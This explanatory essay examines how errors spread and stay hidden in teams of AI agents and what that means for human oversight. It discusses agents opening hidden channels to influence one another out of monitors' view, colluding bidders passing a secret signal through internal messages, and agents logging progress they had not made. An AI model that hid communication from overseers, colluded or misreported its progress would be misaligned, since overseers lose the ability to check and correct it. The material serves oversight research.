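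Whether a team helped depended on the task. The largest gain was in financial analysis, where adding an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 80.8%. One agent could study regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The largest loss was in Minecraft, where independent agents solved 17.0% of tasks and a single agent solved 56.8%, a relative drop of 70.0%. A single agent crafted a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see. Across all benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average.

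The study also gives a formula that predicts success from the model, the task and the coordination measurements. It explains about 37% of the variation in configurations it wasn't fitted to (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed coordination measurements add little. The full formula correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers applied it to three newer models doing web research, it wrongly predicted every time that the hybrid would be best.

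The experiments measured whether agents completed tasks and involved no human overseers, so any conclusion about oversight is an inference. It seems reasonable to infer that a person has more to read when a hybrid takes 44 turns to finish a job that takes a single agent seven, and that an orchestrator removes some errors before they reach that person. The study didn't test whether the person would catch the remaining errors.

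### How one error reaches every agent

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed individual errors from agent to agent. They treat a false claim much as epidemiologists treat an infection. An agent is infected if it states the claim or relies on it, and merely mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. If s is the probability that an agent is infected, then from one round to the next

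s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏ (1 − β s_j(t))],

where the product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the chance that reading an infected agent's output passes the error on. δ is the chance that an infected agent drops the error, whether through its own correction or an outside check. The first term covers agents that stay infected, and the second covers agents that catch the error from at least one source.

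The chance that an agent adopts the error therefore rises with the number of infected agents it reads. With β at 0.37, the chance in a single round is 37% if it reads one infected agent and 75% if it reads three.

While few agents are infected, the error grows if β × ρ > δ, where ρ, the network's spectral radius, reflects how strongly the agents feed back into one another. It is 3 for four peers that all read one another, and about 1.7 for an orchestrator that exchanges messages with three workers. Suppose β is 0.2 and δ is 0.4. Among the peers, β × ρ is 0.6, so the error spreads. In the orchestrated team, it is about 0.35, so the error dies out. A system that doesn't meet this condition can still be unsafe. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, yet an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call their risk score a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

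When the model was fitted to real runs, β ranged from 0.37 among peers to 0.92 in a chain. δ was never above 0.025, which means agents almost never dropped an error once they had adopted it.

In these runs, the researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. They used six popular frameworks for building agent teams: two chains, two with a central hub, and two in which agents broadcast to one another. In five of the six, every agent ended up with the error, including, in some teams, agents assigned to review the work. Agents probably give an instruction more weight than an ordinary mistake, so the experiment is better evidence of how errors spread once accepted than of how often agents accept them.

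In the two hub frameworks, an error that began at the hub infected 100% of the system. An error that began with a worker infected only 9.7% of the system in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it had to get past the hub to spread further.

Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections face more resistance because later work has been built around the error. Their evidence is that, on average, a correction at step 2 came after one round of contaminated work and a correction at step 6 came after 3.9. These figures measure how much work someone would have to redo, but showing that late corrections fail more often would require a count of how many succeeded at each step.

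The proposed defence is a filter between agents. It splits each message into separate claims, compares them with claims it has already confirmed, and returns any that conflict. Where resources allow, it also checks uncertain claims against outside evidence. In tests with deliberately inserted falsehoods, the filter kept the final output free of the error in 89% to 94% of runs, depending on how strict it was, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own work. The strictest filter used about 4.5 times as much text per usable result as self-review and took 218 seconds instead of 92. When the filter detected errors but could not block them, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the error, barely more than the 2.2% with no protection at all.

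### When corrections arrive late

Intervention can also do harm if it responds to an old state of the system. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) uses a result from control theory, the mathematics of feedback systems such as thermostats. Suppose the agents' estimate of a cost has been $100 too high for some time, and a verifier removes half of the error it measures each round. Without a delay, the error falls to $50, then $25, and soon disappears. If the verifier uses the estimate from five rounds ago, it keeps subtracting $50 after the error has gone. By the seventh round the estimate is $225 too low, and it later swings to more than $460 too high.

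In the simplest version of the model, with e for the error, k for the strength of the correction and d for the delay in rounds,

e(t + 1) = e(t) − k × e(t − d),

and the error dies away only if k is above zero and below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)). That limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, about 0.62 with two and about 0.28 with five. A slow verifier therefore has to be a gentle one. In the full model, agents also move towards one another's estimates, and some "correctors" always hold the true value. A persistent source of error can then leave the group with a wrong answer even when the system is stable.

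Itkin measures delay in rounds of conversation rather than minutes. If a person takes an hour to check a claim, that therefore adds no delay if the agents wait, but may add hundreds of rounds if they carry on. The holds described in the previous section would avoid this problem only if they stopped the agents from using the claim as well as stopping the payment.

The model also gives a way to place a limited number of correctors, which is to add them one at a time, each time choosing the agent that most reduces a measure of how far random disturbances would scatter the group's beliefs. This is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible reduction. In an example with 15 agents in three linked clusters, eight correctors chosen this way cut the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement cut it to 2.5, and choosing the agents with the most connections cut it to 2.9. Lower scatter doesn't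 always mean smaller errors, though. Itkin gives a small network where the placement with less scatter has the larger average squared error. Nobody has yet tested the method on language-model agents.

Itkin tested the effect of delay on groups of agents in two ways. In the first test, the groups estimated eight numerical quantities. A separate program that knew the true answers computed each correction, and the researcher told the agents to follow it. With a five-round delay, estimates varied significantly more in five of the six models. In those five, 96% to 100% of runs went clearly both above and below the true value, compared with at most 4% of runs without a delay. Because the program computed the corrections using a mathematical rule, the test shows that agents can pass an oscillation along, but not that ordinary fact-checking produces one.

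In the second test, which was closer to practice, three agents answered 400 factual questions alongside four fixed sources of wrong answers. Another copy of the same model checked their claims either immediately or five rounds late. The agents declined to answer so often that Itkin couldn't tell whether delay made their errors more or less variable. For now, the claim that late verification is dangerous is plausible but rests on theory.

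### Central control or local discretion

The results on hubs again raise Perrow's dilemma about where decisions belong. A tightly coupled system needs orders from the centre that everyone follows immediately. If the system is also complex, it needs people close to the problem who are free to investigate and improvise, which conflicts with central control.

Researchers of high-reliability organisations reply that authority can move between people as conditions change. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found a strict hierarchy for routine matters. When flight operations became intense, decisions passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, and even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop operations. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick added that long training gives people shared assumptions, so they can act separately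 but consistently. The centre mostly controls the training and the rules.

This answer works well for aircraft carriers, but carriers have advantages that many systems lack. Crews practise constantly, several people watch the same operation, and an aircraft that misses its landing can usually go round and try again. Being able to try again is a form of slack, which suggests that carriers are less tightly coupled than the reactor Perrow had in mind.

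Agent teams could easily copy part of this arrangement. Any worker, automated check or clerk could be allowed to halt the process, with only a designated person able to restart it. Shared assumptions are more difficult, because copies of one model have them from the start, without training as a crew, but probably share blind spots too. Two sailors watching a deck are useful because one may see what the other misses. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the reviewing agents often adopted the error instead of catching it.

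Williams and Yampolskiy advise adding centralised control. An orchestrator makes a team simpler to inspect. Ten peers that all communicate with each other have 90 one-way links, while ten workers that communicate only with an orchestrator have 20, all of which start or end at the orchestrator. The scaling study's factual-error results and the low infection rates from workers' errors also support their advice.

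Whether centralisation helps depends on where errors begin. In the framework with infection rates of 100% from the hub and 9.7% from a worker, the average rate is about 19% if a tenth of errors start at the hub and about 55% if half do. An orchestrator that only routes work according to fixed rules will seldom be the source of errors. One that is a language model, reading unverified documents and summarising them for all the other agents, could be the source quite often.

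Developers may also want to save money by using a weaker model as the orchestrator. On the web-research benchmark, Kim and colleagues found that teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator solved slightly more tasks than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator, in all three model families. The differences were only two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, so they could be due to chance. Even if real, they concern average performance, and a weak orchestrator may still make the mistakes that spread furthest. The advice to centralise therefore seems sound only if something independent checks what the orchestrator tells its workers.

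Another option is to set rules centrally but apply them locally, which is close to what Weick described. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, tests a commercial system that uses fixed rules, and no language model, to check each handoff between agents against a written contract. It can stop the process when a handoff breaks a rule. In one insurance example, the agents were about to pass on a payout of €1,310 when the contract allowed €810, and the system halted them before payment.

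Elina's first version reported better results in all six simulated workflows. A later review of all 94 halts found that 35 were false alarms on correct work, which the scoring had often counted as successes. If false alarms count as failures, the system made four of the six workflows worse. In 22 of the 35 false alarms, a safety mechanism had carried over its state from earlier trials and switched the checks to their strictest setting, where they failed to recognise evidence the agents had supplied. The vendor ran these tests itself, on a single base model. Elina says the faults have since been fixed but hasn't yet reported new live runs.

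The local checks did not depend on an orchestrator, but they shared rules and settings, so a fault in those could affect all of them. Elina suggests sending blocked handoffs to a human reviewer, who could release the correct ones. At the rate in these tests, more than a third of the cases sent to the reviewer would have been false alarms.

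## Why loose coupling can hide failures

A missing alarm can do far more harm than a false one, which wastes a reviewer's time. When one part of a tightly coupled system stops, the parts that depend on it stop too, and somebody comes to find out why. Delays, buffers and backups keep the other parts running, but they also remove this crude warning. This is why loosely coupled systems are said to make failures harder to detect. Studies of schools, process plants, cloud computing and messaging software each support this claim with a different mechanism. The studies all predate today's AI agents, but the mechanisms are easy to reproduce in the invoice system.

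### Faults that stay where they are

Karl Weick described the trade-off in *Educational Organizations as Loosely Coupled Systems* (1976). A school can carry on while one classroom goes badly, because the other classrooms hardly depend on it. Weick counted this as an advantage, since trouble doesn't spread, but he also saw that it makes the trouble harder to repair. The healthy parts have little influence on the bad one, so any help from them will probably be weak and late.

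Suppose a supplier changes the layout of its invoices and the AI agent that reads them can no longer find the amount. In a tightly coupled design, the agent halts, all 500 of the day's invoices wait, and the clerk hears about it within the hour. In a loosely coupled design, the agent moves any invoice it can't read to a separate folder and goes on to the next. If this supplier sends three invoices a day, the company still pays 99.4% of its invoices on time. A month later, when the supplier threatens to stop deliveries, the folder holds 90 unpaid invoices.

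The folder is still the better design for every other supplier. It needs an alert that goes off when an invoice has sat there for more than a day.

### Corrections that hide a decline

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings look normal until the controller can no longer compensate, and the operator then takes over a system already in serious trouble. She concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously rather than gracefully.

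In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar problem in defence in depth, the practice of placing several protections between a hazard and the harm it could do. When one protection fails or someone bypasses it, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. People under pressure to cut costs therefore get no sign that the safety margin is shrinking, and several protections can decay at the same time.

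Suppose the reading agent in the invoice system misreads 2% of the 500 daily invoices, and the matching agent corrects 99% of the misreadings using the company's orders. One wrong payment goes out about every ten days. The company then buys a cheaper scanner, and the misreading rate rises to 20%. Wrong payments rise to one a day, which a clerk might dismiss as bad luck. If the order database later goes offline and the matching agent lets invoices through unchecked, 100 wrong payments go out in a day. Someone tracking the number of corrections would have noticed the problem much earlier, because it jumped from about 10 a day to 99 when the new scanner arrived.

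Agents absorb many errors in this way. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) examined 1,828 traces from nine combinations of agent team and benchmark for local errors that did not decide the outcome on their own. It found at least one in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. In one successful run, an agent's algebra led to an impossible equation. The agent switched to a computer search, found the right answer and never went back to the faulty reasoning. A person who checked only the answer would have had no reason to look further.

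The successful runs contained 225 such errors. Agents repaired or worked around 97 of them, later steps accepted another 51, and most of the remaining 77 had little effect or were of little interest. A language model labelled the errors, and two people audited 45 of the traces. Both agreed with 64 of the 73 labels they had both reviewed, but between them they found 21 errors that the model had missed, so the true rates may be higher.

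These errors can matter even when they look harmless. Huang and colleagues returned runs to the point of an error, replaced the faulty step with a corrected one and let the team continue. In a team built with the MetaGPT framework, this rescued 47.2% of failed runs on multiple-choice questions, compared with 1.0% when the team resumed from the same point without a correction. Four of the seven configurations showed a clear gain. However, the corrections came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is probably stronger than the models in the teams, so some of the gain may come from the stronger model's input rather than from removing the error.

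### Observers who see different things

Cloud engineers use the term "gray failure" when a component is partly broken but passes its health checks. Peng Huang and colleagues described the problem in *Gray Failure* (2017), drawing on Microsoft's cloud services. They argued that its defining feature is a difference in what observers detect. The fault affects the applications that use the component, but the software that should detect failures registers no problem.

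The company's bank might start rejecting payments to foreign accounts because the requests lack a required code. The paying agent would send each request, record the payment as submitted and move on without waiting for the bank's reply.

| Observer | Evidence available | Apparent state |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime monitor | The paying agent answers a test message every minute | Working |
| Approving agent | The queue accepts its approvals | Working |
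| Clerk | The dashboard shows the usual number of submitted payments | Working |
| Foreign supplier | No money has arrived for three weeks | Broken |

If the paying agent had been required to wait for confirmation, the first rejection would have blocked the queue and the clerk would have noticed. The company can keep the looser design if it compares the approved payments with the bank statement each morning, which would reveal any missing payments within a day.

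A monitor may also raise no alarm because it is checking the wrong thing. Elina reports two benchmark episodes in which the active rules did not match the state they were meant to check, so they produced ineffective or false findings. She recommends testing each rule on realistic messages before anyone takes a lack of alarms to mean that nothing is wrong.

### Messages that separate cause from effect

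In a publish/subscribe system, components post messages to a shared service, and other components register for the kinds of message they want. Patrick Eugster and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (2003), identified three ways this decouples the sender from the receiver. The two don't need to know about each other, run at the same time, or wait for each other. Programmers can therefore add or remove components easily, but if no component receives a message, the sender may not get an error.

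For example, the company adds a fraud-checking agent that subscribes to messages labelled "new invoice". A programmer later changes the label to "invoice received" and updates the matching agent, but forgets the fraud checker. It now receives no invoices and raises no alerts, which looks the same as a month without fraud. When someone discovers a fraudulent payment weeks later, the paying agent's record contains no sign of the changed label. An identifier that follows each invoice through every message would show that this one never reached the fraud checker. An alert for subscribers that have stopped processing messages would have revealed the problem sooner.

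Even with a complete record, people and programs tend to attribute a failure to the place where it became visible. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a failed web search. Diagnostic methods often attribute the failure to the last agent, which reported finding no results, although an earlier agent may have caused it by writing too narrow a query.

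### The case against the claim

Tightly coupled systems fail more visibly, but this doesn't always help operators respond. The operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments, and Knight Capital's losses kept growing after its staff had noticed a problem. Tight coupling can make a failure quicker to notice but harder to understand, and it can leave less time to act.

Loose coupling can also improve detection. In the same 1976 paper, Weick suggested that a system with many independent parts may sense its surroundings better than one whose parts all move together. For example, the agents missed the wrong account number in the shared supplier file because they all relied on that one file, so in this case tight coupling hid the failure.

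Narrow interfaces also give a monitor a clear place to measure. Elina demonstrates this with three agents that handle intake, pricing and invoicing. The pricing agent applies a 40% discount although the contract allows only 10%. Its arithmetic is correct and its message has the right format, so the invoicing agent would normally issue the invoice. A check between the two agents compares the discount with the contract and rejects it. The comparison is easy because the discount passes through one known place as a number. If the agents worked in one long shared conversation, a monitor would first have to find the discount and work out which of several proposals the team had adopted.

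The demonstration shows that such a check can work, but it doesn't measure how often it will. Without the contract, the check could only confirm that there was a discount in the right format. The check also can't catch an error that nobody has written a rule for.

### Locating the fault in a trace

Several experiments have measured how hard it is to find the source of a failure in the traces of agent teams. They show how much an overseer can expect to learn from these traces, but they can't settle the dispute because they didn't compare tightly and loosely coupled versions of the same team.

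In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which provided the baseline, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 agent systems. In each log, three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The marking took them about 84 hours in total, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their judgements.

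The researchers then gave the job to language models. A model that read the whole log at once named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. A model that read one step at a time, stopping when it saw a mistake, found the right step in 14.2%. No single method achieved both results. Random guessing would have found the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12%, so the models were much better than chance at finding the agent but only slightly better at finding the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero.

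The models did better in aggregate. For the one hand-built team in the dataset, every method identified the agent that caused the most failures. A manager could use this to decide which agent to improve, even without a reliable explanation of any single failure.

*MASPrism* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) improved on some of these results with a small language model that reads a log without generating any text. The method measures how surprising each step is, given what came before. It then identifies which earlier steps the model draws on most when it reads the surprising ones, and ranks those as possible sources.

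Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead improved the record itself. They collected 220 failed runs with everything each agent received and produced, and kept the systems working so that an investigating agent could re-run them from a suspect step. The table gives results for investigators that did not know the right answer to the task, as is usually the case for someone supervising a live system.

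| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASPrism | Long, about 52 steps on average | n/a | 27.6% |
| A2P, an earlier method | Long | n/a | 20.7% |
| MASPrism | Short, about 9 steps on average | n/a | 36.5% |
| A2P | Short | n/a | 43.7% |
| Investigating agent | Full traces from Chen and colleagues | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Investigating agent with re-runs | Same | 60.6% | 27.6% |

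The first four rows use the logs from Zhang and colleagues and the last two use different ones, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. MASPrism's lead on long logs is less impressive than it looks, because it amounts to only four of about 58 logs. Even the best method picked the wrong step more often than the right one.

MASPrism's preliminary analysis says more about masking. In the long logs that the small model could read in full, the five most surprising steps included the source of the failure in only 26.7% of cases. When Liu and colleagues used the surprising steps to search backwards, the five best candidates included the source in 64.7%. The visible symptom is therefore a poor place to stop but a useful place to start. (The same figures for short logs are 53.6% and 96.4%, but five candidates cover more than half of a nine-step log.)

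In the experiment closest to the question of coupling, Chen and colleagues removed information from the traces. With the full trace and the right answer to the task, the investigating agent found the correct step 30% of the time. Without a record of what each agent had received, it found the step 19% of the time. When they also removed the description of the team and its setup, accuracy fell to 17%. Accuracy at naming the right agent fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. These results suggest that the quality of the record matters a great deal. A loosely coupled team that logs every input could well be easier to diagnose than a tightly coupled one that logs only outputs.

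Some errors, such as an inconsistency between two agents that each behaved sensibly, are visible only in the trace as a whole. To find these, *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of possible errors. A model decides whether the whole trace supports, contradicts or leaves open each one, and only then looks for the agent responsible. On the logs from Zhang and colleagues, the best F1 score for naming both the agent and the type of error was 7.39 out of 100. F1 goes down with both false accusations and missed errors, so it isn't comparable with the percentages above. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved this score, up from 7.32 with an ordinary prompt, but its score for naming the agent alone fell from 55.6 to 43.3. The method recognised types of error better in every model tested, but it did not reliably connect them to the right agent.

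Scores are low partly because it is hard to say what the right answer is. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame a later verifier if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it. If the reading agent copies a wrong account number and the approving agent fails to check it, the reading agent is at fault under the first rule and the approving agent under the second. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible explanations and that benchmarks should allow for this.

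A more serious limitation for oversight is that these methods start with a run that somebody already knows has failed, and when a failure is masked, nobody has started looking. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, by Pathak and colleagues, addresses the earlier problem of noticing the failure. According to Elina, they treat drift, repeated cycles and missing details as anomalies in a run. This can reveal problems that no explicit rule covers, though the verdicts are only probable. An anomaly detector would also struggle with the wrong account number, because nothing about those payments looks unusual.

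### Tools that help people read traces

Because automated diagnosis is unreliable, other researchers have concentrated on helping people diagnose failures themselves. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) organises a trace into three layers: the overall plan, the actions within it, and the raw record of each operation. Twelve developers each diagnosed one failed run with DiLLS and another with a plain chronological log, spending up to 20 minutes on each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their confidence was also higher with DiLLS, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42. The tool was especially helpful for finding bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot when reading one message at a time.

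Three developers examined each case under each condition. With DiLLS, all three reported 58% of the failures, compared with 20% for the plain log. The tool may have made the failures clearer, or it may have directed everyone to the same highlighted steps. The study had no independent list of the real failures, so its results don't show which explanation is right or whether some of the additional findings were mistakes.

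The summaries also depend partly on the agents' own accounts of their progress. One participant noticed that the agents had recorded progress on a new plan although they had got no further with it than with the old one. She found out why by opening the detailed record. An overseer who relied on the progress markers would have missed the problem.

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares several runs of the same task by lining them up at shared milestones, such as the point where a team has extracted the structure of a database, whatever method it used. This is a promising way to uncover masked weaknesses, because an agent that recovers from an error in one run may not recover in the next. If the company processed the same smudged invoice ten times, it might find that the account number varied, even though the run that led to a payment got it right. Yan and colleagues developed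 the tool with five developers and evaluated it through a case study and expert interviews. They report that it helped developers find where runs diverged, but this is weaker evidence than the measured comparison for DiLLS.

### Hidden coupling

Hidden coupling is a dependency or channel between parts that the designers believed to be separate. For example, the company might buy its approving agent and its fraud checker from different vendors without knowing that both vendors use the same underlying model. A diagram of the system would show two independent checks, but a document that misleads one would probably mislead the other.

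Agents could also create channels themselves. Suppose the approving agent and the fraud checker never exchange messages, but both can add notes to a supplier's record. The approving agent writes "account confirmed" on one record, and the fraud checker reads the note and skips its own check. The diagram still shows no link between them. Someone monitoring each agent separately would see one write a routine note and the other pass an invoice, and could easily miss that the first influenced the second.

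The possibility of such channels weakens the argument that loose coupling contains failures, which assumes the separation is real. An organisation should therefore test whether its system is loosely coupled, as well as consulting the diagram. One test is to look for errors that coincide too often. If two checks each miss 5% of wrong account numbers and their errors are independent, both should miss the same one about 25 times in 10,000 cases. If both miss the same one 400 times, they have something in common. It could be a shared model, a shared file or just a bad scan that confuses them both, and someone would have to investigate which.

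This test finds shared weaknesses, but it could easily miss a channel that agents use only occasionally. Finding such channels requires monitoring the places where agents can leave information for one another, including ones that nobody intended for messages.

### Practical drift

What people do can also drift away from a system's written rules. Scott Snook called this practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of how two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The helicopter crews, the fighter pilots and the controllers in a radar aircraft had each adapted the written procedures to their own daily work. For instance, the helicopters and the fighters were using different radio frequencies. These differences had few consequences while the groups worked mostly apart. When the aircraft met, the groups suddenly depended on one another, and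 each wrongly assumed that the others still followed the written procedures.

Practical drift involves both loose and tight coupling. While a system is loosely coupled, local habits can change without any visible effect. If the system then becomes tightly coupled, even briefly, all the changes show up at once, when there is little time to respond.

The same thing could happen to the invoice system. The written procedure requires the clerk to phone a supplier before the agents use a new account number. The clerk is busy and starts to phone only about invoices over $500. Some months later, the software team shortens the overnight hold to ten minutes because it assumes the clerk still checks every new account. Each change seems sensible to the people who make it, and nothing goes wrong for a year because few suppliers change banks. Then a fraudster sends new account details in the names of 200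 suppliers, each with a $400 invoice outstanding, and the agents pay out $80,000 before anyone has reviewed any of the new details.

No agent has malfunctioned in this example, so searching the agents' traces for a faulty step would turn up nothing. The company would have to compare its written procedure with what the clerk and the software team now do. A drill with a fake account change would be an easy way to find out what they do.

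### When the claim holds

In the loss formula for held payments, loosening the coupling increases h, the delay before harm. Masking increases n, the time people take to notice a fault, and often u, the time they take to understand it. The looser design gives an overseer a better chance only if h grows by more than n and u combined. A 12-hour overnight hold is very useful if the clerk checks the waiting payments against an independent source before releasing them, but almost useless if the clerk stops watching because the queue looks normal and then learns of the problem from a supplier three weeks later.

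The claim that loose coupling hides failures therefore holds when a fault can persist in one part without stopping the others and nobody measures what passes between them. The claim is much weaker when the parts exchange a few well-defined values, people can compare those values with an independent source, and the system records every correction. For AI agents, this conclusion rests mostly on analogy and on studies of traces. There is no experiment that changes only the coupling of an agent team and measures how long people take to notice a fault.

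## Readable and unreadable links between components

People can check the values that pass between two agents only if they can read them. When the agent that reads invoices sends the matching agent a supplier name, an amount and an account number, a program can log all three and check the account number against the supplier's contract. A developer could instead copy thousands of numbers from inside the first agent's neural network straight into the second's. This may be faster, but no field holds the account number, so the program has nothing to check against the contract. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of such links, Liu (2026) points out that agents' text messages also serve as an audit log. Without these messages, the developer has to build a separate log.

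### Passing internal states

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, the model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, uses it to choose a token from its vocabulary, and reads that token back in as its next input. Liu estimates that one token can carry about 15 to 17 bits of information, while the hidden state has room for more than 40,000. Much of that space may hold nothing useful, but the difference explains why researchers expect to gain something by using hidden states directly instead of converting them to text.

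*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which agents pass each other internal states instead of text. In one version, four copies of the same model work on a question in turn, as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner feeds each hidden state back in as its next input instead of choosing a token, after a fixed conversion into the format its first layer expects, and does this for up to 80 steps. It then passes the critic its key-value cache, the results from every layer that a model stores to avoid reprocessing earlier material. The critic places this cache in front of its own and continues. Only the solver writes text, so the plan, the criticism and the revised plan are never put into words.

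*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) links two different models by training a small network to convert the first model's cache into a form the second can use and add it to the second's own cache. The converted cache replaces a short written analysis of the question. In one pairing, the first model took 1,312 milliseconds to write that analysis, while converting the cache took 90. *Thought Blocks* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saves more time by building the whole internal message at once instead of step by step.

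The reported gains over agents that communicate in text are as follows.

| System | Accuracy | Text tokens | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, agents in a chain | 2.8% higher | 70.8% fewer | 4 times faster |
| LatentMAS, specialists and a summariser | 4.6% higher | 83.7% fewer | 4.3 times faster |
| Cache-to-Cache | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher | n/a | 2.5 times faster |
| Thought Blocks | n/a | 45.7% fewer | 8.6 times faster |

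The savings are more convincing than the accuracy gains. In the main results for LatentMAS chains, the 24 accuracy differences from text teams range from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.4, with an average gain of about 1.5. On one set of competition maths problems, the chain's advantage with a mid-sized model was equivalent to one more correct answer out of 30, but it used 8,953 tokens compared with the text team's 38,596. The LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache experiments used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't show what the largest commercial models would gain.

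Later work makes less of the process readable. *Recursive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) connects agents in a loop that feeds the last agent's internal output back to the first, and the agents exchange no text during the intermediate rounds. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) builds on this design, leaving the agents unchanged and training the connections between them with an objective based on the final answer. That objective does not reward connections for carrying information a person could interpret.

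These links also tighten functional coupling. A clerk or another vendor's model could replace an invoice agent that sends text, but neither could produce a cache that the next agent can use without a specially trained converter. *Structured design* warned in 1974 against connections that refer to something inside a module, and passing a cache is an extreme case of this.

### Whether the receiver uses the message

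In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether a team that does better with an internal link does so because the second agent uses what the first one worked out. They gave the second agent a cache from the wrong question. The substitute came from the same system and had the same format, so only the content was wrong.

The cache's content mattered a great deal when the receiver needed a fact that only the sender had. One model answered every question correctly with the right cache, but only 23% to 25% with a cache that lacked the fact, about the same as guessing among four options. On standard benchmarks, where the receiver could work out the answer alone, swapping the cache made little difference. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4,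 so most of the benefit there came from having any well-formed cache, regardless of its content. The released version of Cache-to-Cache did not detectably transfer specific content, even when the receiver needed it.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found more mixed results with smaller samples. The link raised one model's score on a set of hard maths problems by 15 points, and 8.33 points of that gain remained when the message came from a different problem.

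The most worrying result for an overseer came when the receiver needed the sender's fact but got a cache from another question. In about 64% of these cases, it gave the other question's answer. An approving agent in the same position might approve an invoice using another supplier's details, and the log would contain only the approval. If the agents had communicated by text, an overseer could read the wrong supplier's name in the message.

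*KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that breaks if someone alters the cache in transit. The watermark could reveal tampering, but it can't show that the sender's information was accurate.

### Monitoring an unreadable link

Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" to LatentMAS, in which each agent also writes a text version of its work. The next agent still receives only the cache. They checked 100 of these texts from school maths problems by hand. When the final answer was right, 77 of 80 texts were correct, and when it was wrong, 18 of 20 contained an error. A reviewer who investigated every faulty text would have looked at 21 cases and found 18 of the 20 failures.

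This is encouraging, but a text can be right or wrong along with the answer without describing what the cache contains. The same model produces the text and the answer from the same question, so a confusing question could cause errors in both. Writing the texts also takes some of the time that the internal link saves.

One published example shows how useful the texts can be and how easily people can misread them. In the problem, a doll costs as much as three action figures. The solver wrongly added the price of a toy car and got $54 instead of $50. Zou and colleagues trace the mistake to the refiner's text, but the critic's text, one step earlier, already links the doll's price to the car.

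*HyLaT* (2026) trains agents to communicate through both text and an internal channel, keeping text as a permanent part of the link. The paper reports that this lowers communication overhead while preserving interpretability. An overseer would still need to know whether anything important travels only through the internal channel.

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026) monitor the internal messages directly. They record each message with an identifier that ties it to the receiving agent's next public action, learn what ordinary messages look like, and flag unusual ones that push the receiver towards harm. They measure that push by comparing the action with what the receiver does when they block the message or replace it with a harmless one. In simulated auctions, the monitor was good at telling colluding bidders from the others. However, the researchers designed the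 secret signal themselves and told the receiving agent to expect one. The monitor also needed a matching harmless run for comparison, and a company would have to generate one for every message it wanted to check.

It is reasonable to infer that people lose some oversight when agents stop communicating in text, but no study seems to have measured how much. Kaur and colleagues come closest, but they didn't compare their monitor with a person who reads only the public transcript. A direct test would plant the same errors in two versions of a team, one whose agents exchange text and one whose agents exchange caches, and count how many a reviewer catches in each.

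Liu advises using internal links between tightly coupled agents when speed matters and the user doesn't need to see the message, and using text where people need to oversee the result, such as in final answers. This is sensible for low-stakes work. In a payments system, though, a final answer of "approved" does little to help the clerk find a mistake an agent made three steps earlier.

### Automated driving

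Developers of automated driving face the same choice inside a single vehicle. In a modular system, a perception stage turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. A prediction stage estimates where each object will go, and a planning stage chooses the car's path. An end-to-end system instead uses one network trained to go from sensor data to a path, often by imitating recorded human driving.

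Suppose a car passes too close to a cyclist who has swerved around a parked van. An engineer checks the modular system's log and finds that perception placed the cyclist correctly, but prediction gave only a 5% chance of a swerve. She changes the figure to 60% and reruns the planner. If the new path leaves more room, she has found the faulty stage.

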